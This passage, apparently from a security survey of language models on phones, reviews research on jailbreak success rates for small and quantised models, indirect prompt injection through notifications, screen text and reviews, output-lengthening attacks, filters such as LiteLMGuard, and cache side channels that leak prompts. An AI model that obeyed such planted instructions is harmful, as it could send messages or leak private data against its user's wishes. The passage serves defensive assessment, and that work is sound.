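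Rounding affects how well an attack transfers between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. An attacker can search for text that makes only the 4-bit version comply, by raising the probability of a compliant answer there while lowering it on the 16-bit version. A developer who tested only the 16-bit version would miss the problem. The effect so far is modest. In Agnihotri and colleagues' test, an ending found this way widened the gap in harmful answers between the two versions from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, mostly because the 16-bit model refused more often. Quantisation can also make attacks harder. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that quantised code-writing models were often more resistant to altered prompts than the originals.

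### Instructions hidden in what the phone reads

Many attacks on assistants need no optimised text. When a user asks for a summary of a message, the app combines its own instructions, the user's request and the message into one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to follow only the app's instructions and the user's request, but the model processes all three parts with the same weights. If the message contains an instruction to the assistant, the model may treat it as part of the request. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires only a way to get text into the model's input.

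An assistant that operates other apps reads far more than messages. On Android, many such assistants use the accessibility tree, a structured list of the text and buttons on the screen that exists mainly for screen readers. Processing it takes less computation than processing a picture of the screen, but it can include text that the user can't see. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, placed instructions in nine locations on real Android phones. In eight of them, the instruction was to abandon the task, open the settings and report the phone's build number.

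Those locations differ widely in who could realistically write there:

| Location of the instruction | Who could plausibly put it there |
|---|---|
| Notification or calendar event | Anyone who can send the user a message or an invitation |
| Web page | The page's owner |
| Note or the notes field of a contact | Someone who shares the note or contact with the user, or has access to the account |
| Pop-up over another app, or invisible screen text | The maker of an app or web page that the user has opened |
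| The assistant's stored guide to an app | Someone who can change the assistant's files |

Deivasigamani and colleagues placed the text themselves, so their success rates assume that delivery has already worked. Averaged over the locations, the rates ranged from 15% to 82%, depending on the assistant software and model. The models had 31 and 35 billion parameters and did not run on the phones, so the rates do not apply directly to a model running on a phone. One of the most effective instructions was an extra item on a shopping list, presumably because an instruction that looks like part of the task is harder to recognise as foreign. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with each model in one assistant, MobileRun, but in none of five trials with the stronger combination of model and assistant.

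An assistant that reads the screen as a picture is still exposed to adversarial inputs, because other people write much of what appears there. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited screenshots from ten popular apps so that a review, comment or profile contained a lure. Across five models, none of which ran on a phone, the assistant took the attacker's preferred action in 23% to 30% of 1,111 cases. The lures avoided open commands and read like ordinary posts, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss many of them. However, the study deliberately used goals for which the altered item was a plausible choice, so some of these actions may have been ordinary mistakes.

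Android blocks some routes that work on desktop websites. *MobileProbe* (2026) points out that because Android isolates apps from one another, outsiders mostly cannot insert invisible elements into another app's screens. They have to put adversarial inputs where the app normally displays other people's content, such as in comments and advertisements.

### Why acting through other apps raises the stakes

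A hidden instruction can make an assistant that only summarises give the user a false or misleading summary. An assistant that can tap and type might send a message, buy something or change a setting before the user notices. Such an assistant can also undermine the isolation between apps. A shopping app cannot normally read the user's messages, but an assistant with permission to use both the shopping and messaging apps might follow an instruction in a product review and copy a private message into a public reply.

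These assistants can also be attacked in more places. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) identifies 11 in how a phone assistant interprets language, operates the screen and carries out system actions. The most exposed assistants in its tests were vulnerable in eight ways.

The usual success rate can understate the harm, because an attack that fails halfway may already have done some. In Deivasigamani and colleagues' most resistant combination, the attacker obtained the build number in 15% of trials, but the assistant took at least one unauthorised step towards it in 27.5%. Opening the settings is harmless, but if the first step were sending a message, it could not be undone.

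### Inputs that waste time and battery

Some attackers only want to make the model keep writing, so they look for input text that makes its end marker less likely. If the marker had the same probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, the average answer would be $1/\varepsilon$ tokens long. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 2% to 0.05% would therefore lengthen the average answer from 50 tokens to 2,000. At 10 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes 200 seconds instead of 5.

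Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish two patterns of excessive output. In "overthinking", the model stays on the subject but adds needless detail or reasoning. In an example from *DRAINCODE* (2026), a model wrote two correct lines of code, then kept adding unnecessary ones until it reached its length limit. In "unbounded drift", the output strays from the task and may repeat indefinitely, because each repetition makes the next more likely and the loop can sustain itself.

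Most methods for causing such drift need the weights, according to Zhang and colleagues, but Manu and colleagues caused it with queries alone. Their evolutionary search found openings of three to seven tokens for Phi-3, a small open model. In 25.2% of trials, the model wrote at least twice as many tokens as fit in its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). With a second method, which trained a small network to write the openings, the model reached that length in 64.3% of trials. But the openings were the model's entire input, with no instructions from an app. A model continuing a fragment is less likely to stop than one answering a question.

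Recent phones are often faster than 10 tokens per second. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) reports 55.7 tokens per second for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a OnePlus 15's main processor and 23.0 on its neural processing unit. At those speeds, 2,000 tokens take 36 seconds on the main processor and 87 on the neural processing unit. Heat slows a phone down if the work continues. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro generated 819 tokens 20 times, with a second's rest between runs, and went from normal temperature to hot. Each run took between 20 and 35 seconds.

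A single long answer uses little of a phone's battery. If the phone draws 5 watts while generating and its battery holds 15 watt-hours, 200 seconds of generation uses just under 2% of the charge. Emptying the battery would take about 54 such answers, or three hours of continuous generation, so the attacker would need an assistant that processes incoming messages automatically or an app that keeps retrying. For most users, the more likely harm is a feature that hangs and a phone that gets warm.

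These attacks depend less on the type of chip than an older kind of attack does, because every extra token takes time and energy on any chip. In the older kind, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model produces fewer zeros in its intermediate results. Huang and colleagues note that this wastes energy only on chips that save work by skipping zeros.

App developers can limit the damage by capping the length of answers. At 10 tokens per second, a 100-token cap limits a successful attack to 10 seconds of generation. On Android, AICore serves only the app in the foreground, rejects requests that come too quickly and can cut off an app that exceeds a longer-term battery quota. But an attacker who makes an app use up its quota could leave the user without that app's AI features until the quota resets.

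## Adversarial success rates on small and quantised models

Many small language models answer harmful requests even when asked directly. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested, on a server, 59 models from 15 families with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, counting a direct request as one method. The average success rate across the 12 methods was above 40% for 36 models (61.0%). When asked directly, 22 models (37.3%) gave a harmful answer more than half the time.

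The second figure reflects weak safety training and doesn't measure an attacker's skill. It also affects the first figure, because the average includes plain requests. Excluding them would raise the number of models with an average above 40% to about 41, since disguising a request mostly helps against models that refuse plain ones.

The table shows one small model from each of ten families, and a larger StableLM for comparison. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request based on the target's replies, for about 20 rounds. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with a harmless question and escalates over several turns.

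| Model | Plain request | PAIR | Crescendo | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% | 27.5% |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 15.7% | 87.1% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.4% | 54.3% | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 64.3% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 72.9% | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 72.9% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| PhoneLM 1.5B | 34.3% | 82.9% | 41.4% | 44.6% |
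| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.3% | 74.3% | 40.0% | 52.8% |
| H2O-Danube3 4B | 48.6% | 87.1% | 47.1% | 53.9% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 75.7% | 84.3% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 18.6% | 75.7% | 40.0% | 51.4% |

MobiLlama 1B has a lower average attack success rate than Llama 3.2 3B only because it handles disguised requests so badly. Asking directly worked better against it than any of the 11 other methods. It is less safe than Llama 3.2 3B when an ordinary user asks a harmful question directly.

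PAIR was the most effective method overall, with a success rate above 60% on most models. Part of its lead over the plain question comes from extra tries, because PAIR revises its prompt in rounds and the plain question was not revised. The study's newest models date from April 2025, and it did not include Apple's models or Gemini Nano.

### Size matters less than training

Across the 59 models, size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate. The rank correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Larger models tended to be easier to attack with AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks that wrap the request in a long, elaborate template (rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.50).

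Wang and colleagues attribute this to comprehension, since a model has to understand a complicated request before the request can mislead it. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were much less likely to answer plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71) but more likely to comply with Crescendo attacks (0.54). The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because these correlations treat all 59 models as independent even though models from one family share much of their training.

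Models of the same size gave very different results depending on their training. MiniCPM 2B answered 18.6% of plain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but 45.7% after a further stage of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The preference data probably favoured helpful answers and contained too few refusals.

The 12 attack methods had an average success rate of 28.9% against the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rates were 6.7% and 1.6% against two models of the same size that other developers had trained on safety reasoning. A small model can therefore learn to resist these attacks, although the rates don't measure how many harmless requests those two models refuse.

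### A second study with much lower rates

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 small models, also without running them on phones, and found most of them fairly good at refusing plain harmful requests. The two studies largely agree on which model families are weak, but differ on how weak they are.

| Model | Plain requests answered, Wang | Plain requests answered, Yi |
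|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 4.7% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 64.3% | 21.0% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 71.4% | 63.8% |

Differences in the questions explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues' 70 questions include some on political lobbying and government decisions, which usage policies restrict but a well-behaved model might reasonably discuss. These were among the categories that models answered most often. The studies also used different AI judges, a classifier based on Llama 2 13B in one and Llama Guard 3 8B in the other.

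Even attacks with the same name gave different results. AutoDAN succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B 10% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 58% in Yi and colleagues'. Against the 1-billion-parameter version, it succeeded 30% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 5% in Yi and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' search ran for an average of only 1.7 rounds, so the amount of searching may have differed too. An assessor should not treat either team's rates as properties of the models.

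In Yi and colleagues' tests, larger models were often less safe than smaller ones from the same family, although the paper concludes that larger models are safer, especially against jailbreaks. The average success rate across five jailbreaks rose from 34.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 50.4% for Qwen2.5 3B, and from 7.4% for Llama 3.2 1B to 23.5% for Llama 3.2 3B.

### How far judges disagree

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) provides the best measurement of a judge's errors on small models. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version of a model had written them, and compared the labels with those of an AI judge, Qwen2.5 14B. The labels matched on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models tested.

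The errors were mostly in one direction. For Qwen2.5 3B, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies and Kaya in 38.3%. Most replies stopped at a limit of 128 tokens, often just after the model had started to comply. Kaya and the judge applied different rules to these replies, both defensible. Kaya counted a reply if it had clearly begun to provide what was asked, while the judge usually counted it only if the harmful content itself appeared.

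A judge that misses many successes also makes differences between models look smaller. When Kaya compared the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 3B, the rate of harmful replies rose by 6.2 percentage points according to the judge and 19.4 points according to the human labels. Kaya's figures imply that the judge counted about 49% of real successes and 4% of failures as successes. This would reduce a true rise of 19.4 points to about 9, so the two results are roughly compatible. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33 points, and it comes from one person's labels.

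AI judges may agree much more closely with each other than with people. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 results that Gemma 3 12B had already judged, and the two agreed on 89.9%. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on which of the two judges is used, but both could make the same mistakes.

### Whether quantisation weakens refusals

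A four-bit version of a model can refuse more often, less often or as often as the 16-bit version, depending on the model and on how the developer rounded its weights. In the table, Kadadekar's rows show the change in refusals from the 16-bit model, and Kaya's rows show the change in compliance. MLX is Apple's machine-learning software, and the other three methods are those Kapelinski and Kreutz compared.

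| Model and test | 4-bit method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests (Kadadekar) | AWQ | Refusals down 61.8 |
| | GPTQ | Refusals down 68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests (Kadadekar) | AWQ | Refusals down 22.7 |
| | GPTQ | Refusals down 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts (Kaya) | MLX default | Compliance down 10.3 |
| | AWQ | Up 1.0, within error |
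| | GPTQ | Compliance down 5.2 |
| | Q4_K_M | Up 2.5, within error |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reply already begun for the model (Kaya) | MLX default | Compliance up 6.2 |
| | AWQ | Compliance up 4.8 |
| | Q4_K_M | Down 1.2, within error |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the two studies' results differ even for quantisation methods with the same name. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by more than 20 percentage points, while in Kaya's tests AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ made the model comply less. The studies used different prompts and probably different quantisation software.

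Kadadekar's largest drops were in the 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B models, whose answers also matched reference texts about 8 points better than the 16-bit model's did. Quantisation rarely improves a model, so something else, such as the prompt format, may have changed at the same time.

The results for Qwen2.5 are no more consistent. Wang and colleagues found that AWQ reduced jailbreak success on Qwen2.5 models by 15.9%, averaged over their methods. Yi and colleagues saw no clear weakening of Qwen2.5 1.5B with AWQ or with GPTQ at 4 or 8 bits, but Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same model gave worse answers and refused less often. The results for Q4_K_M agree better. This format changed refusals by at most 2.7 points on any of Kadadekar's six models, according to the judge, and caused no clear shift in either of Kaya's tests.

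Kaya also tested whether the specific rounding errors matter or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. If $W$ is the original weights and $\hat{W}$ the rounded ones, the rounding error is

$$E = \hat{W} - W$$

Kaya built models with weights $W + aE$ for several values of $a$, where $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the quantisation errors. Setting $a = 1$ gives the 4-bit model, and $a = -1$ reverses the sign of every error. Other versions shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

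For Llama 3.2 3B, the six random versions lowered compliance by an average of 1.1 points, a much smaller change than the real rounding error caused. The mirror image of that error shifted compliance by 3.7 points in the opposite direction, though that result alone was not statistically significant. Qwen2.5 3B showed the same pattern with the signs reversed. The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular errors, which helps explain why studies of different 4-bit versions disagree.

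Half of the real error ($a = 0.5$) was enough to make Llama 5.8 points less compliant, while the probabilities it gave to ordinary text hardly changed. A developer who checks only a compressed model's text quality would miss such a shift. The lower compliance did not make Llama safer overall, because the 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

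Comparing single answers before and after compression does not show whether the overall rate has changed. Even at 8 bits, the judge's label changed for about 10% of prompts on both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate stayed about the same.

One proposed explanation for why quantised models stay safe is that they keep the original refusal direction, the difference between how a model internally represents harmful and harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that quantised models kept this direction while pruned models, which have some weights removed, did not. But in Kadadekar's tests the direction barely moved (cosine similarity above 0.97) even in models that had lost most of their refusals, so an intact direction is not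 enough to show that a model still refuses.

Phone makers should test the exact version they ship. None of these experiments covers Apple's 2-bit models.

### Five defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested four defences on all 59 models and a fifth, R2D2, on three of the weakest. They measured memory use on their server.

| Defence | Effect on attack success | Main weakness | Extra memory |
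|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which rejects prompts with a very improbable stretch of text | Almost 0% for gradient-guided endings | Almost no effect on fluent rewrites such as PAIR's | 563 MB |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a model that classifies prompts | Roughly halved for most attacks | Only 2% lower for SimpleAdaptive | 2,886 MB |
| Retokenisation, which splits words into unusual tokens | Down to about 20% for most attacks | Can garble harmless requests too | 8 MB |
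| Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction | At most 16% lower | Little effect on weakly trained models | None |
| R2D2, training against attacks | From 58% to 10% on average | Almost no effect on Crescendo | None |

The perplexity filter does not protect the models that need it most, because Wang and colleagues set its threshold to let plain harmful requests through, and 22 of the models answer most of those. Retokenisation sometimes works only because it confuses the model. For example, MobiLlama 1B misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant answer. It could misread an innocent question in the same way.

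R2D2 is the defence best suited to a phone because all the work happens before the model ships. It reduced the success rate of SimpleAdaptive, the attack used in training, to 0%, but PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time.

In Yi and colleagues' tests, a larger filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, cut the success rates of two jailbreaks to between 0% and 2% on four small models. These results probably overstate the filter's protection, because the same model also judged whether each attack had succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if Llama Guard classified the harmful prompt as safe and the harmful answer as unsafe. At 8 billion parameters, the filter is also larger than any of the models it was protecting.

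### LiteLMGuard, a filter that runs on the phone

LiteLMGuard is a prompt filter small enough to run alongside a phone's language model. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025, *LiteLMGuard*) built it from ELECTRA, a text classifier with about 15 million parameters, which take up some 30 MB at 16 bits. The filter checks each prompt before it reaches the language model and blocks any that seem unfit to answer. It works with any model because it doesn't use the model's weights. This is useful if someone has tampered with a downloaded model so that it is safe at full precision but unsafe once quantised.

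Nakka and colleagues trained the LiteLMGuard filter on 2,440 prompts written by GPT-4o, half of them harmful, and tested it in an Android chat app with seven quantised models. Without the filter, three models (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5) gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of plain harmful requests. The filter reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. It blocked 94% of harmful prompts overall, including every one that used DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in a fictional scene.

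The delay was small on all three phones.

| Phone | Average delay by test set | Slowest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 12 | 132–143 ms | About 320 ms |
| Pixel 8 | About 155 ms | About 480 ms |
| Samsung S21 | 105–136 ms | About 215 ms |

The detection rates are less certain than the delays. Nakka and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, which can greatly overstate the number of harmful answers. The 170 harmful requests they tested on may also be less distinct from the training data than they argue. They paired each training prompt with each request in the larger test set and found that only 124 of the 292,800 pairs were highly similar. But that test set has only 120 requests, so many of them could have a close match in the training data.

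The 94% figure was measured only on harmful prompts, so it does not cover false alarms. On a separate set of prompts like those used in training, the filter wrongly blocked 1.6% or 2.9% of the harmless ones, depending on which label the researchers counted as positive. At a rate of 2%, someone who makes 50 harmless requests a day would have about one blocked. Nakka and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for text that gets past the filter. A phone's owner could also avoid the filter by using a different app.

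### From test models to phone assistants

Apart from LiteLMGuard's tests, these rates were measured on servers and computers. Wang and colleagues also ran 4-bit versions of four of their models on a OnePlus phone and typed in harmful queries by hand. All four remained vulnerable. The researchers conclude that phone hardware makes no difference, but a few hand-typed queries can't show that the success rates are the same.

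The closest result to a shipped phone feature is RSAC's 76% success rate against Apple's on-device model, which predates Apple's stronger safeguards.

Refusal tests are also a poor measure of whether a model will follow instructions hidden in a message or web page. "Forward the last message to this address" contains nothing harmful, so a model can refuse every question about weapons and still obey it. A filter like LiteLMGuard, which looks for harmful topics, would probably let it through. The attack success rates that Deivasigamani and colleagues reported for hidden text on phones, 15% to 82%, are therefore a better guide to this risk.

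Older attacks on phone apps had high success rates, but they did not target language models. In the studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues tabulate, 47% of 1,250 apps contained models vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and an attack using imitation models succeeded 66.6% of the time across ten apps. Two other attacks required changing the app itself. One inserted a hidden trigger into the models of 54 out of 116 apps, and the other tampered with image processing in 81.56% of 320 apps.

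The energy attack did not target a language model either. On phone chips including the Snapdragon 845 and 8 Gen 1, it made the model use more battery power without reducing its accuracy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report the increase as 14% to 21% in their text but 25% in their table. An increase of either size would noticeably shorten battery life under constant use but would not disable a phone.

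### Where the attacks break down

Some attacks fail because the model can't interpret them. Wang and colleagues found that the model families that best resisted complex jailbreaks also gave the answers least relevant to the request. Translation had a similar effect. TinyLlama 1.1B answered 71.4% of plain harmful questions in English, 5.7% in Swahili and none in Bengali. A phone maker that installs a more capable model loses this protection.

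Harmful answers from weak models are also less useful to attackers. Answers to successful attacks on Dolly, an early 3-billion-parameter model, had a repetition rate of 80%, compared with under 5% for the larger models that Wang and colleagues tested. TinyLlama sometimes repeated a generic phrase and gave none of the details an attacker would want. A judge may still count such an answer as a success, so the rates for the weakest models overstate the practical harm.

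There is only weak evidence that a short context window blocks long jailbreaks. AutoDAN succeeded 17.1% of the time on the version of Phi-3-mini with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and 32.9% of the time on the version with a 128,000-token window. Its prompts probably fit within 4,000 tokens, so the gap may come from a difference in training rather than the window.

The strongest attacks, including PAIR and Crescendo, need the model's replies, which an app with a narrow function hides from the attacker. Someone who emails a stranger, for example, normally can't see what the stranger's notification summariser makes of the message. Ready-made jailbreak templates need no replies, but they succeeded much less often than PAIR in Wang and colleagues' tests. The templates worked 3.4% of the time on Phi-4-mini (37.1% for PAIR), 16.9% on Llama 3.2 3B (72.9% for PAIR) and 26.6% on Qwen3 4B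 (72.9% for PAIR).

An attacker can recover some of that feedback by running PAIR on their own copy of the model and sending only the finished text. Fluent rewrites may transfer better than optimised token strings. Across the 59 models, persuasive rewrites already published by other researchers succeeded 34.3% of the time, about as often as new ones Wang and colleagues generated (32.9%).

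## Side channels open to another program on the device

A phone's operating system stops one app from reading another app's memory, but the apps still share a processor. A malicious app can therefore measure how a language model in another app affects the shared hardware. The most detailed of these attacks monitor the processor's caches and have recovered readable text on desktop and laptop PCs. Phones differ from those PCs in ways that block some of these attacks and weaken others.

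### How a cache gives away a table lookup

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data in lines, usually of 64 bytes each. Reading data that is already in a cache (a hit) is much faster than fetching it from main memory (a miss). *ARMageddon* (Lipp, Gruss and colleagues, 2015) reports that on the OnePlus One, a phone from 2014, a miss took more than 500 processor cycles on average, while getting data from another core's cache added only about 40 cycles. An app can tell a hit from a miss by timing its own reads.

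The embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, leaks because each token has its own row. The row for token number $i$ begins at

$$\text{address}_i = \text{start of table} + i \cdot D \cdot b$$

where $D$ is the number of values in a row and $b$ the number of bytes per value. A row of 3,072 values at half a byte each takes 1,536 bytes, or 24 cache lines. When the model reads the token "Sam", those 24 lines enter the cache and the lines for "Pam" stay out, so anyone who can find out which row has just arrived knows the token. Most of the model doesn't leak in this way, because it multiplies by the same weights in the same order whatever the text is.

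Flush+Reload is one of two ways a spy program can find out which memory a victim program has used. It works on memory that the two programs share. When two programs open the same file, the operating system usually keeps one copy of it in memory for both. The spy removes a line of that file from the cache, waits, and then times its own read of the line. A fast read means that another program has used that line in the meantime.

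Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. A cache is divided into sets that each hold a few lines, and every memory address maps to one set. The spy fills a set with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. A slow read means another program's data has pushed some of the spy's data out. The spy learns only that the victim used one of the many addresses that map to that set.

### Watching the embedding table

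Gao and colleagues used Flush+Reload on a desktop with an Intel Core i9-13900K. The victim ran models of 3 to 10 billion parameters in llama.cpp, a popular program for local inference. The spy program opened the same model file and monitored one address in every row of the embedding table. It needed no special privileges and never sent the model a request.

The answer is easier to recover than the prompt. Each new token passes through the embedding table before the model generates the next one, so the spying program sees the answer's tokens in the right order and at regular intervals. During prefill, the prompt's tokens all pass through the table within a very short time, in no reliable order. "Dinner moved to eight, can you tell Sam?" might arrive as a sequence beginning "Sam, eight, tell, to, dinner". A ten-token prompt has 3.6 million possible orders, though few of them make sense.

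Two fine-tuned language models then reconstruct the text from the recording. The first repairs the answer using the regular timing of its tokens, since a hit between two expected tokens is probably noise and a long gap probably means a missed token. The second infers the prompt from the repaired answer and the unordered prompt tokens. Gao and colleagues trained both on artificial recordings, made by adding random errors to public conversations, so the attacker never has to profile the victim's machine. Both models can run on another computer, since the spy program only has to make the recording.

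Recovered answers had an average character similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and recovered prompts 82.7%. The average cosine similarities were 98.7% for answers and 98.0% for prompts, though the paper's abstract swaps these two figures. The table gives the range across the five models for each set of prompts.

| Prompts | Average prompt length in tokens | Character similarity, prompts | Character similarity, answers |
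|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, short factual questions | 12–13 | 79.8–91.4% | 90.9–97.7% |
| UltraChat, general conversation | 19–21 | 84.3–90.2% | 88.9–98.9% |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 30–33 | 73.6–75.5% | 87.7–98.2% |
| ChatGPT-Roles, role descriptions | 48–57 | 65.7–73.9% | 91.6–99.6% |
| SQuAD2, passages with questions | 180–209 | 32.2–34.4% | 89.8–93.2% |

The average of 82.7% is high because most of the test prompts were short (24 tokens on average). Giving all 25 combinations of model and data set equal weight lowers the figure to about 70%. A phone assistant that summarises an email reads a prompt more like those in the last row, where word overlap with the original was still 51% to 57%. An unordered list of words can easily include a name or a diagnosis.

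Most of the information about the answer came from the cache, not from the language model's guesses. In a test on two of the victim models, just joining the observed tokens in order produced answers only 10.3 percentage points less similar to the originals. For prompts, leaving out the model that restores the order reduced similarity by 46.4 points. The attack also recovered "freddy krueger", a name that was not in the artificial training data.

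The attack worked against all ten inference programs that Gao and colleagues tested on the CPU. When a GPU ran the model, the attack still worked against nine of them because they left the embedding lookup on the CPU. The tenth, Hugging Face's Transformers, did the lookup on the GPU, where the spying program could not observe it. Weiss and colleagues argue that a model that fits entirely in GPU memory usually keeps its embeddings there too, which would make the attack much less general. The test of ten programs is better evidence than that argument, at least for the versions tested.

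Every machine in the study had an Intel processor, and switching between Intel models still caused problems. The i9-13900K predicts which data a program will need and fetches it early. This produced about 5.6 million false hits per second until the researchers changed how the spy program stored its list of addresses. The attack would probably need similar changes to work on a phone processor that behaves differently.

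### Watching tokens turn back into text

Weiss and colleagues attack detokenisation, the last step of inference, in which software looks up the text for each chosen token number. This happens on the main processor even if the whole model is on a graphics card. The lookup table is in the victim's private memory, so the spying program has to use Prime+Probe. It watches the level-1 data cache, the small cache closest to each core, which has only 64 sets on the PCs they tested.

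The set that token number $r$ uses depends on the size $E$ of a table entry, the size $P$ of a memory page (4,096 bytes), the size $B$ of a cache line (64 bytes) and the number $N$ of sets (64):

$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{rE \bmod P}{B} \right\rfloor \bmod N$$

If each entry takes 32 bytes, tokens 1,000, 1,001 and 1,128 all map to cache set 52, and a spying program that detects activity there can't tell which of them the model generated. About 500 tokens share each set in Phi-3-mini, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000, and about 2,000 share each set in Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,000.

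The spy also has to measure at the right moment, because the lookup is very short and other programs keep using the same cache. It therefore runs Flush+Reload on the detokenising code, which the operating system shares between programs, and starts measuring when that code runs. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, this trigger detected 97.66% of them with no false alarms.

A single trace is still rarely enough to identify the token, and a classifier given one was right less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues sorted the traces into 64 groups and replaced each trace with the symbol of its group. A symbol carries at most 6 bits of information, while picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15, so the other 9 bits have to come from knowledge of the language. They fine-tuned a language model to translate strings of symbols into English. After "share some common", for example, few of the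 roughly 500 tokens the next symbol could stand for would make a sensible sentence.

On full answers from UltraChat, the success rate was between 57% and 87%, depending on the machine, software and model. For the first 32 tokens of an answer, it was only 26% to 62%. The gap is probably partly because the AI judge accepted a reconstruction if it captured the topic, and a longer answer gives more chances to do that. No set-up reproduced more than about 0.5% of full UltraChat answers exactly.

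The errors tend to be in the details that an attacker wants. One reconstruction that counted as a success had changed a paragraph about Yale's medical school into one about Ohio State's, with most of the surrounding sentences intact. The language model had trained on other answers from the same collection as the test answers, so an attacker who doesn't know what kind of text to expect would probably do worse.

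The attack worked less well on newer hardware. On a laptop with a 13th-generation Intel processor, it recovered 38.4% of first segments from Phi-3-mini and 32.0% from Llama 3, compared with 57.5% and 39.7% on an older laptop. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to the processor's predictions of which data to fetch next. The rate was also low, about 30%, against the live assistant program OpenClaw. The attack does tolerate a fair amount of noise. It still succeeded for about 30% of first segments on the older laptop when the researchers corrupted 15% of the symbols at random.

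### What the other published attacks need

Weiss and colleagues compare the requirements of their attack with those of two others on local language models. One of these, *Spill the Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025), uses Flush+Reload on embeddings in memory shared by the main processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. It recovered tokens and parts of API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services, but the processor and card do not share memory this way by default.

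MoEcho, by Ding and colleagues (2025), attacks mixture-of-experts models. These models have many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them to run for each token, depending on the text. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), MoEcho infers properties of the prompt from how heavily the model uses each expert, and reconstructs the answer from the sequence of experts.

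| Attack | Source of the leak | Requirement for the model or processor | What the spy must share or read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Embedding lookup | Lookup on the main processor | The model file in memory |
| *Spill the Beans* | Embedding lookup | Lookup on the main processor | Memory shared with the graphics card |
| MoEcho, main processor | Choice of experts | Mixture-of-experts model; two threads per core | Memory pages holding the experts |
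| MoEcho, graphics processor | Choice of experts | Mixture-of-experts model | Graphics performance counters |
| Weiss and colleagues | Detokenisation | Two threads per core | The tokeniser's program code |

Most small models use all their weights for every token, so MoEcho does not apply to them. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced activates only some of its parameters at a time, but it updates the selection only periodically. An attacker would therefore see a few selections per answer instead of a new one for every token, which might reveal the kind of request but is unlikely to reveal its wording.

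### Data left behind in graphics memory

Some graphics processors used to leak data that another program could read without measuring timing. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in chips from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. Programs take turns using a small, fast memory on these chips, and the affected chips did not clear it between turns. A spy program that ran just after the language model could read the data the model had left there. On an AMD desktop card, this data was enough to reconstruct the answers of a model with 7 billion parameters. The spy program collected the vector that goes into the final layer and used the public model's weights to compute the next token.

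Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices, and Imagination supplied a corrected driver to device makers. Arm's Mali graphics processors did not have the flaw. An older phone that no longer gets updates may still have it, so an assessor should check the chip and its firmware as well as the assistant's version.

### Sharing a core, a file or a library on a phone

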